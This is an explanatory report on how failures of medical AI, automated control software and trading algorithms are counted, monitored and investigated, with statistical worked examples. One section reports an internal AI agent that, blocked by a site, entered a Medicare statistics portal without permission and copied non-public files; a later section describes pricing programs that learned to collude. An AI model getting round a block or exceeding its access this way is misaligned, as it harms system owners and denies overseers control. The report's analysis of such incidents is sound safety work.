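| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
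| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

The manufacturer's deadline drops to five working days if an event requires urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. If a dose checker passes a tenfold overdose and a nurse catches it, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone, even though the near miss reveals the same fault that a death would.

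A report names the device and the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), and includes codes for the problem and a written description of what happened. Manufacturers often add the results of their own investigation. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year. The public has long searched them in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026, the FDA launched a replacement that publishes reports in real time, and it planned to add device reports by the end of May. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), notes that the duty to report stays the same, so the new system makes reports easier to search but no more complete.

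A report does not prove that the device caused the problem. The person who files it may only suspect the device, and often nobody has examined the device or confirmed the circumstances. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using reports to calculate how often a problem occurs, to compare devices, or to judge whether a problem has become more common. The number of events is also uncertain, because some manufacturers may combine many malfunctions in one quarterly summary, while several people may report the same incident separately.

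### Before and after AI in sinus surgery

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021, about three years after TruDi went on sale, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

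According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

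Both stroke patients are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection". Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the device.

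Integra is right about what a report can prove, but that does not show that the system is safe. Manufacturers can also be wrong about their own products. In the 1980s, the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine wrongly insisted that the machine could not have given overdoses.

The reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. Calculating the change in risk would require the number of operations, which Reuters does not give. If surgeons used TruDi 2,000 times a year throughout, reports rose from 1.3 to 12.5 per 1,000 operations. If use grew from 2,000 to 20,000 operations a year, the later rate was 1.25 per 1,000, and the risk did not rise.

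Reporting habits may have changed too. Surgeons who know that a device has new AI software may blame it for an error they would once have put down to bad luck, and news of a stroke or a lawsuit can prompt colleagues to report older incidents. If staff used to report 5% of problems and later reported 45%, that change alone would produce a ninefold rise in reports. An investigator could separate these explanations by checking the date and software version of each incident and comparing the figures with those for a rival system without AI over the same years. The increase does not show that the AI injured anyone, but it is large enough to justify that work.

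### Reports on other AI devices

Reuters also found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Of these, 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Neither number is a reliable count of AI failures. The 1,401 reports probably include many ordinary faults, such as broken parts, and the 115 can miss AI failures because a nurse who doesn't know that an algorithm caused a wrong reading won't mention one.

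Manufacturers and users can also disagree about what counts as a failure. According to 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data appeared on screen, and it had told the FDA that users were confused in some cases. The cause makes little difference to a patient whose doctor never sees the abnormal rhythm, but anyone estimating the algorithm's failure rate would count 16 failures using the reports and one using Medtronic's review.

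*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of such reports. It covered 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices, most of which had no reports. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but its table of product types implies a maximum of 82%.

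A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers of the two products may be more diligent about reporting, and many of the glucose meter's reports describe user errors such as an expired test strip. A system for remotely monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

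The classification of events was also unreliable. The database listed two deaths, but in both cases the family or the manufacturer's notes indicated no link to the device. One injury report concerned a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later developed serious chest pain. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software.

The reports also lacked basic facts. None said where the event happened, so nobody could tell if, for example, a scan reader's failures all came from children's hospitals. The date was missing from 32% of reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43%.

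Some failures cannot appear in a report about one patient. In an example from Babic and colleagues, software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. If the estimates were accurate, about 20 patients would be healthy, but 70 are, so the software is badly wrong. Yet a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report a malfunction, because the software gave that patient a 20% chance of being healthy. Only someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group can find the fault.

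### What recalls add

Recalls are better evidence of a defect than reports are, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. A recall doesn't always take a product off the market, and for software it can mean an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, of which 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures.

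The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Lee and colleagues counted each recall number once for each device it covered, and the affected devices averaged three recalls each. They estimate that only 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year.

They also report that the 43% is about twice the figure for all devices that took the same route to market. Reuters described this as twice the recall rate, which is a different claim. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives an overall recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices authorised up to July 2023, and says this is lower than the rate for comparable devices without AI. The two findings are compatible if manufacturers recall fewer AI devices but do so sooner. The age of the products may also explain part of the difference, because the FDA authorised many AI devices recently and a device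 on sale for 11 months can only have had early recalls.

Many AI devices reach the market without a trial on patients, and devices with no published clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more users and more staff looking for faults, so some of their extra recalls may reflect better detection.

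Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, devices whose public documents did not reveal whether a study existed had a recall risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, a range that includes no difference.

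The same data show that the reporting system misses many defects. Ren and colleagues found no FDA reports, and no manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries, for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and company name, so they may have missed some, but manufacturers apparently discovered about half of these defects without such reports or notices.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

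Researchers found one of the best-documented failures of hospital AI by checking patient records. Hundreds of hospitals had installed a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

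Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert level within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

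Failure reports were unlikely to reveal that the model missed two in three sepsis cases. Sepsis is often hard to recognise, so a missed case looks like a difficult diagnosis rather than a software fault, and doctors who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them without complaining. The model also had no FDA clearance as a device, so the usual reporting duties did not clearly apply. The study covered only one health system, and a lower alert threshold would have caught more cases but also caused more false alarms. Still, the miss rate is far too high to be due to chance.

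Epic disputed the findings and said that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before relying on it. Local training should help with distribution shift, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good record at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

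### How monitoring could measure a failure rate

The Michigan researchers could calculate a miss rate because they had the records of every stay, including those in which nothing went wrong. A hospital that wants a running estimate also needs a count of uses and a way to find failures that nobody noticed. Software can easily log each use, but finding the failures takes an audit, in which experts re-examine a random sample of cases.

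Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 73,000 scans a year and staff report 12 failures, or about one in 6,000 scans. Experts then re-read 3,000 scans chosen at random and find six failures, or one in 500. At that rate, the AI would fail about 146 times a year, and staff would have reported only about 8% of the failures. Because the sample contains only six failures, the 95% interval for the yearly total is wide, from about 54 to 318, but even 54 is more than four times the number staff reported.

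The hospital also needs to know quickly if performance gets worse, for example after an update, and frequent checks create their own problem. If managers test each month's data with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for inspecting wartime production, keeps the total risk below a set level however often they look. It keeps a running score:

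score = failures × ln(p₁/p₀) + correct cases × ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the acceptable failure rate and p₁ is the higher rate the hospital wants to detect. The score is the logarithm of a ratio comparing how well the two rates fit the record. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm. If the true rate is p₀, the ratio has an average of 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

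Take an acceptable rate of one in 1,000, a rate to detect of three in 1,000, and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each failure then adds about 1.1 to the score, each correct scan subtracts about 0.002, and the alarm goes off at 3. The number of failures that triggers it depends on how soon they occur:

| Failures found | Alarm if they occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 150 scans |
| 4 | 700 scans |
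| 5 | 1,250 scans |
| 6 | 1,800 scans |
| 8 | 2,900 scans |

If an update triples the failure rate to three in 1,000 and the hospital starts a new test that day, the test raises an alarm after about 2,600 scans on average, provided experts check every scan. At 200 scans a day, that is 13 days and about eight failures. If experts check only one scan in ten, the alarm takes about 130 days, and the software fails on nearly 80 patients in that time.

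The test is slow to detect a change that follows a long period of acceptable performance. After a year at the acceptable rate, the score would be about −66, and if the failure rate then tripled, the score would take almost nine months to reach 3. Hospitals can avoid this by resetting the score to zero whenever it becomes negative, which is called a cumulative sum chart. But a chart that keeps resetting will eventually give false alarms, about one every four or five months in this example, so the hospital would probably choose a higher threshold and accept slower detection.

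An alarm shows that the failure rate has probably risen, but not why. The software may have changed, the hospital may have started admitting sicker patients, or a new auditor may be stricter. Babic and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a model's training data and to the conditions in which people use it.

One hospital has too little data to monitor very rare failures. The dose checker described earlier fails once in a million orders, and a hospital that places 50,000 orders a year would need about 52 years on average to notice that this rate had tripled. If 500 such hospitals pooled their counts, the alarm would come after about 38 days, during which about eight dangerous orders would have occurred. Pooling works only if all the hospitals run the same version of the checker, count every order and recognise failures in the same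 way. Current rules require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but not how many times they used the device.

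## What accident investigations reveal

A failure report may be only a few lines long, and often nobody has checked it. After a disaster, investigators spend months on logs, interviews and tests, and they can usually explain how one fault led to the next. But they study one event, picked because it ended badly, so their findings can't show how often such faults occur. Only the last of the six cases below involved AI. The others involved conventional software and automatic equipment doing jobs that AI may take over.

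### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them, according to a presentation by Feitelson. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, is based on public documents.

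The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The main hazard was the strong beam firing with no target in its path. Hardware interlocks prevented this on an older model, the Therac-20, but the manufacturer, AECL, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target. Three weeks later, the same thing happened to another patient, and both patients died. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first, but the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it after practising the correction at speed. The fault appeared only when the correction was typed quickly,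 so years of testing by a slow typist could have missed it.

The sixth overdose, in January 1987, had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a check on the equipment's position. AECL had already begun to correct the Tyler fault, but that correction did not fix the counter error.

AECL's own safety analysis in 1983 put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number. The accidents don't give a reliable rate either, because nobody published a count of treatments. If each of the 11 machines gave 30 treatments a day on 250 days a year, about one treatment in 22,000 was an overdose, or about one in 7,300 if each gave ten a day.

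### The North American blackout of 2003

Shortly after 2 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. According to IT World Canada, the software gave operators visual and audible warnings of events on their grid. Its screens showed no sign of the failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was fine. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. Technicians restarted the alarm computer but did not check with the control room that the alarms had come back.

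Just before 4:06 p.m., FirstEnergy lost another line, Sammis-Star. This cut the high-voltage path from the east into northern Ohio and overloaded lines in neighbouring areas, according to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. The cascade ended within about seven minutes, and around 50 million people lost power.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded in its final report that the utilities could have prevented the August 2003 blackout. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, FirstEnergy could have done so by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area in time. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to trim trees.

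The alarm fault shows that software can run for a long time without failing and still contain a defect. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the software had about four million lines of code, and the fault appeared only when two processes changed the same data at almost the same moment. The supplier said its customers had run the system for over three million hours without triggering it. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper limit of one failure per million hours. A hundred control rooms together accumulate a million hours in less than 14 months, so the record was compatible with almost one such failure a year among them.

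### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from two unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that this was the first European blackout in which rising voltage disconnected one generator after another. It lists several causes, and AI is not among them.

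Grid equipment disconnects itself when the voltage gets too high. To hold the voltage down, generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb reactive power, the part of the power flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, describes how this control failed in Spain:

- Earlier that day, operators had damped unwanted oscillations in the grid. The measures worked, but they also raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range.
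- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. They did not respond to voltage, and when they cut their output, they absorbed less.
- Some conventional generators did not absorb as much as the rules required.
- Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

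At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. Together, these generators had been supplying about 8% of Spain's load, based on the total that Digital Substation gives. Each loss removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of these losses, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

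The grid's automatic defences cut off customers, which is the right response when there is too little generation. But cutting load tends to raise the voltage, so this response could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. A safety case that listed these defences as protection against blackouts in general would have been wrong about this one.

The panel recommended automatic voltage control that acts faster than human operators, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). This would address the delay in connecting reactors, but a faulty controller could disturb the voltage faster than anyone could correct it.

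### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes, then recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the crash to one trader's program, which sold 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts within 20 minutes. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary.

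The program used a fixed rule, not AI. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that it sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. Fast trading firms bought some of the program's contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume. At 50,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 4,500, although there were no more real buyers than before.

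In one span of 14 seconds, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The futures exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts, using a mixture of manual and automatic trading.

The regulators' account left out Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the fall.

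Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012, which also did not involve AI, began with an ordinary software update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a setting that, on the server still running the old code, switched on a function Knight had abandoned years before. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades and lost more than $460 million.

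Knight's staff made the loss worse while trying to stop it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to make the same error. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate pre-trade limits, which could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the cause.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When an Australian health institute's site blocked its access to some data, the agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the statistics were aggregated, and OpenAI said it had found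 no evidence of access to patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The table also includes the detection date from Infobae and the public announcement from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
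| 19 June | The agent copies the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

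OpenAI took 53 days to detect the access, then waited another 30 before telling the agency. The government's own systems never detected it. OpenAI found it only by reviewing records of billions of past training and evaluation runs.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor, so it is weak evidence of how much harm an agent could do in a hospital. It does show that a developer can fail to notice for weeks that its agent has entered a system it had no permission to use. OpenAI says it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it later warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access.

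The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It has not released the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so outsiders cannot check the chain of events as they can for the blackouts. Infobae says Australia will make incident reports compulsory, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" this.

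### Patterns that recur

**Removed safeguards.** Removing a safeguard often makes no difference to everyday performance. Suppose software creates a dangerous state once in 10,000 treatments, and a hardware interlock independently fails to stop it once in 1,000 times. Patients are then harmed once in 10 million treatments. Without the interlock, they are harmed once in 10,000, yet a clinic that gives 7,500 treatments a year would still have a 47% chance of an accident-free year. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but its interlocks limited the harm. Three decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so the backup and the main system can fail together.

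**Silent failures.** FirstEnergy's operators could not tell whether their alarm system had failed or there was nothing to report. An alarm program can send a signal every few seconds, so that a separate device can raise the alarm if the signal stops. Operators can also treat silence as evidence of a failure. If a control room normally receives ten alarms an hour at random times, the probability of half an hour without any is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, if the system is working. This method works poorly for an AI system whose alerts are rare. A sepsis alarm that normally goes off twice a week would have to stay silent for about 17 days for the silence to be equally improbable.

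Human supervision protects a system only if staff can notice a fault, understand it and act before the harm is done, and the times in these reports show that they often cannot. A person who can correct a fault in ten minutes could have helped in Ohio, where more than an hour passed between the alarm failure and the cascade, but not in Spain. At Knight, ten minutes would have cost roughly $100 million. The Medicare agent could cause harm without being especially fast, because nobody was watching it.

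Reusing software may be unsafe if it depends on something the new setting lacks. The Therac-25 reused software from earlier machines but lacked their hardware interlocks, and Knight's new code reused a setting that still had its old meaning on one server. A hospital that adapts a general language model to write prescriptions takes a similar risk if it relies on the model's record as a chatbot, where users read each answer before acting on it.

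Better programming alone would not have prevented all of these accidents. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because coding errors played a part. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitting a situation the software would face. The program that set off the Flash Crash followed its rule correctly, so a proof that it did would not have helped.

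### Hindsight and selection

After an accident, people know which warning signs mattered, so hindsight bias makes the danger look more obvious than it did at the time. Suppose that alarm systems at North American utilities freeze 20 times a year, and that one freeze in ten years leads to a major blackout. An investigator studies that one freeze, while operators saw 199 others over the same ten years that led to no major blackout.

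Cutting off some customers as a precaution would clearly have been right on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but it can be a poor general rule. If operators cut off 200,000 people every time the alarm system froze, 40 million people would lose power over the ten years, nearly as many as in the blackout. The investigators had stronger grounds for their criticism than the alarm failure alone, since FirstEnergy had also failed to trim trees near its power lines and did not understand the state of its grid.

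Accident investigations are prone to selection bias because investigators rarely study similar systems that had no accidents. Suppose that reused code played a part in eight of ten trading disasters. To tell whether reuse is dangerous, investigators would also need to know how many trading firms reuse code. If 80% do, those firms have disasters at the same rate as the rest, but if only 40% do, their rate is six times as high.

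The same problem affects the patterns described above. Removed safeguards and silent failures recur in famous accidents, but they may be just as common in systems that have run safely for decades. Accidents that investigators can explain also become better known than unexplained ones. Even the Iberian panel could not explain some of the early generator losses because fault records were missing, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

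Accidents also have to be discovered before anyone can study them. Dave Orr, who heads safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, told the Australian parliament that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar access to Australian sites. This result is encouraging, but its value depends on how many such cases the search would have recognised.

### What near misses add

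A near miss is an event in which a hazard is stopped before it does harm, as when a nurse catches an overdose that the dose checker missed. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they provide more data for statistical analysis. Studying them also reduces hindsight bias, because they include many cases in which the same warning sign appeared but no accident followed.

If nurses are the last safeguard and miss a share m of the dangerous orders that reach them, then

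expected accidents = near misses × m / (1 − m)

Suppose a group of hospitals records 49 near misses a year and nurses miss one dangerous order in 50. The expected number of accidents is 49 × 0.02/0.98, or one a year. The count of 49 near misses has a relative error of about 14% from chance alone. The hospitals would need 49 years to count as many accidents.

The least certain input is m, the nurses' miss rate. If nurses miss one dangerous order in ten, the same 49 near misses imply more than five accidents a year. Planting known errors gives an estimate of m, with the limits described earlier for human reviewers. The miss rate may also rise on the busy nights when dangerous orders are most common. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind, which estimates how likely each real fault at a nuclear plant was to have led to reactor core damage.

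The Therac-25 accidents had precursors of this kind that nobody recognised in time. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped repeatedly whenever a new class of students started using the machine, then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the hospital's physicist found that the students' unusual editing of the treatment data was triggering the same software error. The Therac-20's interlocks had prevented overdoses, so the error had led only to minor repairs. At Knight, systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the order router before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

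Near-miss records only partly correct the bias in accident reports. Like the FDA's failure reports, they depend on staff noticing and reporting events. They also over-represent the hazards that existing safeguards catch well. If a dose checker approves a slightly excessive dose and no nurse can tell that it is wrong, the order never appears as a near miss, however often this happens.

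## Stress tests and simulated markets

No AI system is known to have caused a financial crisis, so there is no such crisis to study and no loss data for statistical models. Bank and market supervisors instead use stress tests to estimate the losses from a hypothetical shock. Researchers also run experiments in simulated markets to see how AI programs can behave when they trade with one another. Neither stress tests nor these experiments give the probability of a crisis.

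### How a stress test works

Supervisors choose a shock, such as a fall in share prices, and calculate what each firm would lose. More ambitious tests also model the further losses from forced sales.

Take a group of funds that hold $100 billion of one asset, paid for with $20 billion of their own money and $80 billion of loans. Their lenders let them hold at most five times their own money. If the price falls by 4%, the funds have $16 billion of their own money left and can hold only $80 billion of the asset, so they must sell $16 billion of the $96 billion they still have. At this level of borrowing, every $1 lost forces the funds to sell $4 of assets. If each $10 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the losses continue as follows:

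| Round | Fall in price | Sales it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the chosen shock) | 4.0% | $16.0 billion |
| 2 | 1.6% | $5.1 billion |
| 3 | 0.5% | $1.5 billion |
| 4 | 0.15% | $0.4 billion |

The later rounds are tiny, and the price ends up about 6.2% lower. A test without forced sales would have stopped at 4%.

Firms' responses are the hardest part to model. A fund might sell something else, borrow from another bank or wait. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England presented a hypothetical market shock to about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, asked how each would respond, and then asked again after telling them how the others' responses had changed the market. In the exercise, the firms' combined actions made the original shock worse. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says in the speech *Agents of change* that AI makes this kind of exercise more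 important. An AI trader is harder to include because a manager answering for it may not know what it would do.

### A loss without a probability

A stress test estimates a conditional loss, which is the loss if the scenario happens, but not how likely the scenario is. The funds in the example lose the same amount whether a 4% shock comes once a year or once a century. Suppose a scenario would cost banks $50 billion. It adds $2.5 billion a year to expected losses if it happens once in 20 years, but $0.1 billion if it happens once in 500 years. The test result is $50 billion in both cases. Expected shortfall does include a probability, but only one estimated from past losses.

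A bank that survives one severe scenario may still fail in a milder one of a different kind. For example, a bank with many long-term bonds could pass a test that assumes a deep recession with falling interest rates, then fail when rates rise. Reverse stress testing reduces this problem by starting from the bank's failure and looking for the mildest shock that would cause it, much as adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a collision. But someone still has to judge how likely that shock is.

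### Similar models making the same trade

If only half the funds in the example had held the asset, the price would have fallen by 4.9% instead of 6.2%. Firms that use similar models tend to hold similar assets and to sell them at the same time.

In the second week of August 2007, before modern AI, several funds that chose shares by computer suffered very large losses while the overall market moved little. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy similar to those the funds used. The strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and regained almost 6% on the fourth. They suggest that one large fund sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the prices of shares that the others also held and forced them to sell too. The evidence is indirect because the funds kept their positions secret, but it suggests that firms can arrive at much the same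 trades without sharing software.

Language models may behave differently from people in this respect. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models. In the version that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

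The price starts at 50. After two traders have bought, it rises to

100 × 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84

A third trader who gets a hint that the asset is worthless has evidence of two good hints and one bad one. One good hint cancels the bad one, so the asset is worth 70 on average to this trader. The trader should therefore sell at 84. Buying because the others bought would lose 14 on average. Hansen and Lee found that language models relied mostly on their own hints and made rational decisions more often than people had.

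In some versions of the experiment, copying others is profitable because the price adjusts too slowly. If two purchases had moved the price only to 60, for example, the third trader should buy despite the bad hint. The models herded in such cases when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit. The models also showed some human biases, presumably picked up from their training text.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used another classic design in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. Participants trade an asset whose true value they can work out, and people often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. Language models kept the price close to the true value and produced only weak bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's.

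That lack of variety matters because similar models can make the same trade without herding, which in the laboratory means ignoring your own information to follow others. Suppose that 100 traders each read a news story and have a 60% chance of deciding to sell. If they decide independently, about 60 sell, give or take five. If all 100 use the same model with the same instructions and it always gives the same answer, there is a 60% chance that all of them sell. The herding experiment gave each trader a separate hint, so it could not test for this. Its results are good evidence against instability from herding, but they provide little evidence about the Bank of England's main worry, which is that many agents will react alike to the same information.

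Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which the instructions given to the models strongly influenced the outcome. Models told to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers kept to those roles, and the market had both bubbles and periods of sensible pricing. Two banks using the same model could therefore trade quite differently if their instructions differed, and similar instructions could lead banks to trade alike even with different models.

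### Learned collusion

Trading programs that learn by trial and error may discover that competing less pays better. The best-known experiment on this concerns shop prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simulated sellers set prices with Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation, usually picks the best one, and sometimes tries another at random. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured collusion as

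profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. Two sellers reached about 0.85, three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response. Both then gradually returned to the high price, following the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness that keeps human cartels together.

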